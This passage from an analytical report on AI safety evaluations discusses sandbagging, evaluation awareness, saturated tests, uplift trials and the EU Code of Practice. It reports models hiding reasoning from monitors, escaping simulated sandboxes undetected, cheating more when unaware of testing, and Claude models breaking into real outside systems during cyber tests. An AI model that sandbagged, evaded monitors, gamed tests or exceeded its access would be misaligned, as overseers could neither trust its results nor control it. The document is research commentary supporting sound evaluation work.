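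One supplier can repeat a mistake across many tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. All four happened in cyber tests built by the same partner, which had accidentally connected the models to the open internet while telling them they were in a simulation. That mistake revealed the models' abilities, but a supplier could also repeat a mistake that hides them, such as a misconfiguration that blocks necessary tools.

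### Deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging, or doing badly on purpose, could be the most complete kind of shared fault, because the model itself takes part in every test.

In a December 2025 report, AISI found that models can sometimes deliberately underperform, or sandbag, when prompted, but it had seen no evidence of models attempting this spontaneously, according to a summary by the law firm CMS, *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). That same month, AISI published results from an exercise that tested ten methods of detecting sandbagging.

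Evaluators can look for signs of sandbagging in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. This works best if the model has to write out its reasoning to do anything difficult. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make oversight possible are weakening. The technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had anticipated.

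According to AISI figures in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, but struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

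AISI also had models try to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. These figures exclude refusals, which made up 64% of Mythos 5.2's runs. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that required the most complicated actions.

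None of this shows that a model has hidden its abilities in a dangerous capability evaluation. But as models become able to do more reasoning without writing it down, finding no sandbagging plan in what they do write becomes weaker evidence that they had none.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how many conclusions one mistaken assumption of this kind could undermine. Its argument about misalignment begins with the claim that the company's models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", such as reasoning or acting without leaving visible signs. The company lists as a limitation that these abilities may be stronger than it believes. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi notes that, according to the report, many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

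The evidence for the claim also comes from tests, which a model with strong covert abilities might be able to distort. thezvi still thinks the claim is probably true for now. Anthropic's report covers models up to mid-July 2026, so AISI's results for Mythos 5.2 do not contradict it, but they suggest the claim will be harder to defend for later models.

### Awareness of being tested

A model has to recognise tests to underperform only in them. In 96% of runs of one AISI pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that test awareness in Chinese models rose within a few months from almost nothing to near the level of American models.

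A model that considers whether it is being tested may still perform as well as it can, so the 96% is not the probability of a shared fault. If a capable model that recognised tests had a 5% chance of holding back in all of them, the probability of the fault would be about 4.8%. Four failures in the invented example would then leave about a 2% chance that the model was capable.

Awareness of being tested does affect some choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) summarises an audit in which Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity. The auditors' pipeline linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models. cheema complains that the company says little about whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

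Two experiments give some idea of the direction, and their results differ. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a small and tentative study, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions included a sentence identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence made almost no difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1.

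*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that all six models studied behaved less safely in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being tested had little effect. Telling it the test's purpose had a large effect, in one direction if the stated purpose was correct and in the opposite direction if it was wrong. Some models may therefore have done badly because they misunderstood what the test was measuring.

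Both experiments measured how models choose to behave, not the most they can do. A model that avoids cheating because it suspects a test may still try its hardest to solve a biology problem. The results show that a model's beliefs about a test can change its score, but they don't show whether those beliefs lower scores in evaluations of dangerous capabilities.

### Saturated tests

A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. If even the hardest question requires less ability than the capability threshold, a model just below the threshold and a model far above it will both get nearly everything right. In the invented example, a near-perfect score would leave the evaluator's estimate at 30%.

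Saturation can affect several domains at about the same time, because a better general model improves in all of them. It can also happen quickly. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* describes Lab-Bench, a set of biology tests published in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 75% on correcting errors in laboratory instructions, compared with about 79% for human experts with internet access.

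Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2, an internal model it did not plan to release, than in earlier reports. The company said its most concrete task-based tests no longer captured improvements, Axios reported in August 2026. According to the technology news site SiliconANGLE, Anthropic was assessing whether AI had doubled the pace of research progress compared with the period before AI began to speed it up, and concluded that it had not.

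Model 2 scored only 1.5 points higher than Mythos 5 on Anthropic's index of general capability, a lead that thezvi equates to about a month of progress. But on a test of how well models could stand in for the company's researchers, it scored 62.8% to Mythos 5's 50.3%. Anyone who looked only at the general index could have missed most of this improvement.

Without useful tests, developers have to rely more on judgement. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 report, METR found that the company's conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 and automated research rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Their answers are valuable because employees see how a model performs in real work. But they work for the same company and may share its assumptions, so their answers can't be counted as independent tests.

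### Checks that do not share the fault

A further check helps most if it would still work when the original tests were faulty. Suppose the evaluator in the invented example adds a fifth test that misses a capable model 20% of the time, and the model fails it too. The chance that the model is capable then falls from 4.2% to 0.9% if the new test doesn't share the original tests' fault, but only to 4.1% if it does. Even a check that misses half of all capable models would lower the chance to 2.1%, provided that its misses were independent.

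Few checks are completely independent. If a fault in the original tests would also affect the fifth test half of the time, a fifth failure would leave about a 2.5% chance that such a fault is hiding the AI's ability.

| Check | Faults it can reveal | Faults it may share |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators with their own tests | Weak elicitation, setup errors, saturated tests | Test awareness, limited access to the model |
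| Fine-tuned versions of the model | Poor prompting, refusals, some deliberate underperformance | Setup errors, saturated tests |
| Different task formats | Setup errors, tasks that suit the model badly | Test awareness, small computing budgets |
| Evidence from use | Test awareness, restricted tools, small budgets | Harms that nobody attempts or notices |

The value of outside evaluators depends on what they can see. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's own report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and the company could have vetoed publication. Reviewers with only a company's report can find gaps in its reasoning, but they cannot discover that a score was too low. Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).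 METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the early warning threshold for automated research.

Outside scrutiny can also reveal faults in a company's own checks. Anthropic found three of its four break-ins by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth only when it was preparing material for METR and came across transcripts that the search had missed.

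However, in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) reported in September that the two companies might not let AISI test new models. AISI did later test a version of Mythos 5.2 before its release. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models for deception, argues that outsiders also need to examine a model's internal workings, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

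Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that prompting misses, and OpenAI tried this with gpt-oss-120b. It may also overcome deliberate underperformance if evaluators can train the model on examples of good answers. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this is impossible for a kind of attack no human has discovered, because there are no examples. Evaluators should also test the fine-tuned model on different tasks, because fine-tuning cannot fix a broken or saturated test.

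Testers could change the format by replacing multiple-choice questions with practical tasks, or by having the model assist human volunteers instead of acting autonomously. If the model fails in every format, a flaw in one of them is a less likely explanation. This evidence is weaker if the same team builds all the versions and gives each the same small budget.

Evidence from real use comes from people who have their own tools and reasons to persist, and the model sees fewer signs that it is being tested. OpenAI has begun tracking the gap between behaviour in safety tests and in real use. But most evidence from real use arrives after release, too late to justify the release. It also covers only what users try and the company notices.

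## When does a threat need its own tests and safeguards?

Developers can't test every conceivable threat separately, so they have to decide when a model's failures in other domains are enough evidence about an untested threat. They are enough if the threat only adds a step to a route to harm that the model has already failed to complete in tests. In several other situations, the threat needs its own tests.

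### When other domains cannot stand in

Some threats depend on data or tools that tests in other domains leave out. For example, a hacking test cannot show whether a general-purpose model connected to a specialised biological model could help design a new biological weapon.

Someone may also train a model for one harmful purpose, such as breaking into computer networks. In the tests in Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), an open-weight programming model failed to take over any of ten practice machines. Meta assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models, so it did not test retrained versions. Those versions might be much better at break-ins while remaining just as weak in chemistry.

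Other harms, such as election manipulation, depend on a model's tendencies or its social setting, which ability scores don't measure. Meta found that its model scored roughly the same as gpt-oss-120b or lower on most tests of dangerous ability, but showed undesirable tendencies much more often.

The thresholds for two threats may also measure different outcomes. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model helped non-experts plan attacks. In its chemical, biological and radiological scenarios, a lone attacker aimed to cause at least 100 casualties. In its nuclear scenario, a smuggler tried to acquire nuclear material and move it across a border. A model that couldn't help the attacker cause those casualties could still help the smuggler.

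Finally, a threat may need its own test because the possible loss is too large to accept the remaining doubt. A small chance that a model can help cause a pandemic justifies a test, even if the same chance that it can help with a minor fraud would not.

### A laboratory trial and a written test

*Uplift* is the extra ability people gain from a model, compared with what they could do using other resources. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured it in the largest trial of its kind in a physical laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI models without safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet.

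Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on five laboratory tasks that stand in for steps in making a virus. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core series of tasks, so the trial found no advantage from AI on its main measure. But so few people succeeded that, even if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time.

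Hong and colleagues then pooled the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes biological uplift as "ambiguous, uneven, and stage-specific", which fits these results.

Written tests had suggested a much larger effect. METR (2026) reports that in early 2025, OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices with AI to novices with only the internet on eight sets of biology problems that could be solved at a computer. The novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets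 that had expert scores.

The two human studies used different tasks and measures of success, so neither refutes the other. But a developer who relied only on the written results would probably have overestimated how much 2025 models helped novices in a laboratory.

One explanation is that novices lacked hands-on skill, which is hard to learn from text. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found another cause in the participants' notebooks and conversations: the models often gave wrong advice.

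One task began with choices that participants could make entirely at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, but only 29 of them used a workable approach in their last attempt. Twelve completed the task, so the success rate in the hands-on stage could have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56).

Models released in 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, so the trial offers little reassurance about current models. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, also warn against relying on laboratory inexperience for security. A trial of novices also leaves out more knowledgeable users. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI because they can ask better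 questions and judge the answers.

Even so, a specific trial can make a later decision easier. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts. The forecasters also judged that if a future trial found fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. A developer could use such a judgement to decide in advance how to respond to each possible result.

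Smaller, shorter trials support weaker conclusions. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that compared how well the company's new model and Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model, helped novices plan biological work. The participants had five hours and did no laboratory work, and the results were not statistically significant.

### One model across four hazards

Gupta and colleagues provide more direct evidence on whether a result in one hazard domain carries over to another, because they tested a single unreleased model in four domains. Their 527 participants wrote attack plans. Some used the model from the start, some used only public sources, and the rest wrote a plan from public sources and later revised it with the model's help.

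Experts graded the plans without knowing which had involved the model. The researchers counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the scoring range, for both new and revised plans.

Only the radiological scenario met this standard, and biology caused the least concern. The quality of the model's instructions did not predict the outcome. Experts rated them at least as good as an expert's in 69% of chemical cases and 68% of radiological ones, but the researchers confirmed material uplift only in the radiological scenario.

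These results also cast doubt on OpenAI's use of biological tests as indicators for chemistry. Expert-level ratings were far less common in biology, at 19%, than in chemistry, and the chemical plans came close to the threshold for uplift in the practical, non-scientific parts of an attack.

The developers trained the model against the radiological problem, updated its content filter and repeated the test. The new version no longer exceeded the thresholds. If they had tested only biology, they would have had no reason to make these changes.

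Nobody carried out the plans, so the grades are expert judgements about what would have happened, and they could be wrong. Another model might also have a different weak point. Both possibilities are reasons to follow the researchers' advice to evaluate each domain separately.

### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" rule

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* lets developers carry some safety evidence from one model to another. The developer chooses a *safe reference model* for one systemic risk, such as cyber offence. That model must meet three conditions:

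1. It was on the market before the EU published the Code's safety chapter, or it passed a full risk assessment and the EU's AI Office received the report.
2. The developer knows enough about its design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to think that the risk from it is unacceptable.

A new model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" for the same risk if it meets three more:

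1. The developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen.
2. The new model scores no higher on any relevant quick benchmark, apart from negligible errors or small gains that do not materially increase the risk.
3. No known difference between the models, including in their tendencies and access to tools, would materially increase the risk.

The developer also has to allow a safety margin for measurement error and missing information.

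A developer that meets these conditions can skip outside evaluation of the new model for that risk and need not give independent researchers free access to the model to study it. If the model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified, the developer can also skip the six-monthly update to its report. It must still look for new risks, run the benchmarks and explain to the AI Office why the model qualifies. If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

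The reasoning is sound if the comparison covers every relevant ability. The route stays the same, so its demands d(r, k) do not change. If the new model and its users have no more of any required ability than the old model and its users had, a route that was closed before is still closed.

When a developer uses a model's biology results to judge its cyberattack risk, the model is the same but the route to harm is different, so the developer has to find out what a cyberattack requires of the model. A biology benchmark can show which of two models is better at biology, but not whether a cyberattack is harder than a biology task.

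The rule has weaknesses even when the hazard stays the same. Models from before July 2025 can serve as references without a full assessment, so a new model may be judged safe by comparison with one whose safety was never tested. The rule also covers only known differences. An update like the one that made GPT-4o sycophantic might leave every benchmark score unchanged, and the developer might not notice the new tendency.

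Small increases could also accumulate if a developer used each new model as the reference for the next. Ten successive increases of 2% compound to about 22%. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that arguments from similarity weaken as systems differ more in design or context.

Meta used a looser comparison to justify releasing its programming model. It compared the model with three existing open-weight models, separately for cyberattack and for chemical and biological threats, and found it generally no more capable. That is reasonable evidence that the release would add little risk, but not that the total risk is acceptable, because Meta did not have to show that the other three models were safe.

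### Whether a test is worth its cost

Suppose that after failures in other domains, there is still a 5% chance that a model has a dangerous untested ability. If it does, there is a 1% chance each year that someone will use it to cause a $10 billion loss. The expected loss is

0.05 × 0.01 × $10 billion = $5 million a year.

A $1 million test would detect the ability 80% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If safeguards would then prevent the loss at negligible cost, the test would save an average of $4 million in the first year, for a net gain of $3 million. More generally, if *p* is the chance that the ability exists, the test is worth buying when

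0.8 × *p* × 0.01 × $10 billion ≥ $1 million.

This is true whenever *p* is at least 1.25%. Failures in other domains can replace the test only if they lower *p* below 1.25%. In the first invented example, the evaluator's estimate of *p* fell from 10% to 2.3% if the existing tests were closely related to the new threat, and to 8.6% if they were not. The new test would be worth buying in both cases.

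If the model fails the new test, the chance falls from 5% to about 1.04%. A second test of the same quality and price would then cost more than it saved.

The break-even chance depends heavily on the size of the loss:

| Possible loss | Expected yearly loss at a 5% chance | Lowest chance that justifies the $1 million test |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $50,000 | None |
| $1 billion | $500,000 | 12.5% |
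| $10 billion | $5 million | 1.25% |
| $1 trillion | $500 million | 0.0125% |

For a trillion-dollar loss, evidence from other domains would have to lower the chance to less than 1 in 8,000. The correlations between benchmarks don't support a figure nearly that low.

A developer can also apply safeguards without testing, but safeguards usually cost something. If they cost *C* million dollars a year, applying them immediately gives a net gain of (5 − *C*) million dollars. Testing first gives (3 − 0.04*C*) million, because the developer pays for safeguards only in the 4% of cases where the test detects the ability. In this example, the developer should apply the safeguards immediately if they cost less than about $2.1 million, and test first if they cost between $2.1 million and $75 million. Above $75 million, the test isn't worth its price.

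Real studies can cost more than $1 million. UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* (2026) describes a grant to study how well benchmark scores track real laboratory ability. In the $10 billion example, a test costing $3.4 million would have a break-even chance of 4.25%.

The company pays for the test, but other people would bear most of the loss. A test can therefore be worth the money to society but not to the company, which is an argument for requiring it by law. The calculation also depends on safeguards working. Users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, so testing one is useful mainly if the developer is prepared to withhold it.

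### Measures for threats nobody has named

Developers can't estimate the probability or severity of a threat they haven't thought of. They can look for new threats, but few have promised to. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published commitments of 12 companies from 0 to 100%. No company scored above 10% for having a process to discover new risk domains, though some may do more than they publish.

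Lee and colleagues propose *discovery-driven evaluation* for AI systems whose hazards nobody can list in advance. The developer claims only that a system is safe for a stated use under stated controls, then searches for unexpected behaviour. After finding a hazard, the developer investigates the cause, adds a safeguard and measures whether the harmful behaviour occurs less often than an agreed limit. Repeating this process as new evidence arrives keeps the safety case up to date, but the measured rates cover only hazards already found.

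Four measures can help find them:

| Measure | What it can reveal | Main weakness | Use with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended red teaming | Unexpected abilities before release | Depends on the testers' imagination, time and tools | Useful before release |
| Staged release | Problems in real use while access is limited | Trusted users may not try what criminals would | Possible only before people can download the model |
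| Incident reporting | Harm by any route, including unforeseen ones | Usually begins after someone has suffered harm | Useful, but the developer cannot withdraw the model |
| General monitoring | Misuse and near misses | Misses what the developer cannot see or does not recognise | Limited mostly to public evidence, such as forums and known malware |

In open-ended red teaming, testers explore a model without a fixed list of threats. This can prevent harm instead of responding to it, so it is the most valuable of the four for open-weight models. The Code of Practice requires some open-ended testing, but as part of assessing each risk the developer has already identified. Testers assigned to a known risk are less likely to find a new hazard domain.

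Staged release lets people use a model whom the developer did not choose as testers. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview, for example, let outside partners use the model while the company could still withdraw it. But small groups of users seldom reveal rare harms. The developer of an open-weight model can still learn something by offering it on the company's own servers before releasing the weights.

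Incident reporting covers the widest range of threats, because the Code of Practice defines serious incidents by their results. Once a developer learns that its model was involved, it has two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five to report a serious cybersecurity breach, ten to report a death and 15 to report other serious harm, including harm to mental health. A death counts even if nobody had foreseen how the model could contribute to it. But someone has to notice the model's role, which is difficult when the harm develops over many private conversations.

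A developer that runs the model on its own servers can find that connection sooner through general monitoring. Automated monitors work best on patterns they were set up to detect, so developers also need people to read unusual cases and a way for users to report problems. For a hosted model, staged release with monitoring is probably the best protection against unnamed threats, because the developer can restrict access as soon as it finds a problem.

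### Few threats or many

Stelling and colleagues found that nine of the 12 companies monitored only two to four threat domains, and most did not explain why they had left others out. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund report that Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear weapons and references to cyber operations from its policy in February 2026, and added sabotage. The policy did not explain the removals. Williams and Freund suggest that the company may consider those threats unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

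Good trials require many participants, which is a reason to concentrate testing on a few hazards. The laboratory trial's 153 participants were too few to settle one question about one hazard, and dividing them among four hazards would have left about 38 for each.

Testing many threats also produces more false alarms. If each of 20 independent tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance of at least one. Researchers can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence from each test, but they then need larger studies to detect real dangers.

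Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift only in the radiological domain, which Anthropic had dropped and OpenAI did not track. Neither company made the model, and radiological weapons may be less destructive than biological ones. But a developer that tested only the most severe threats would have missed this result.

Each repeated test of the same threat also adds less than the one before. If a first $1 million test detects a dangerous ability 80% of the time, a second, independent test raises that to 96%, a gain of 16 percentage points. Spending the same money on an untested threat gains 80 points. The second test is the better purchase only if the first threat's expected loss is more than five times the untested threat's. If the two tests share a fault, the second adds less, and that ratio has to be even higher.

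It therefore makes sense to run cheap, specific tests on many threats and save expensive trials for threats with a large expected loss or unclear test results. Developers should set cautious pass marks for the cheap tests, because a written test can underestimate a threat as well as overestimate it.
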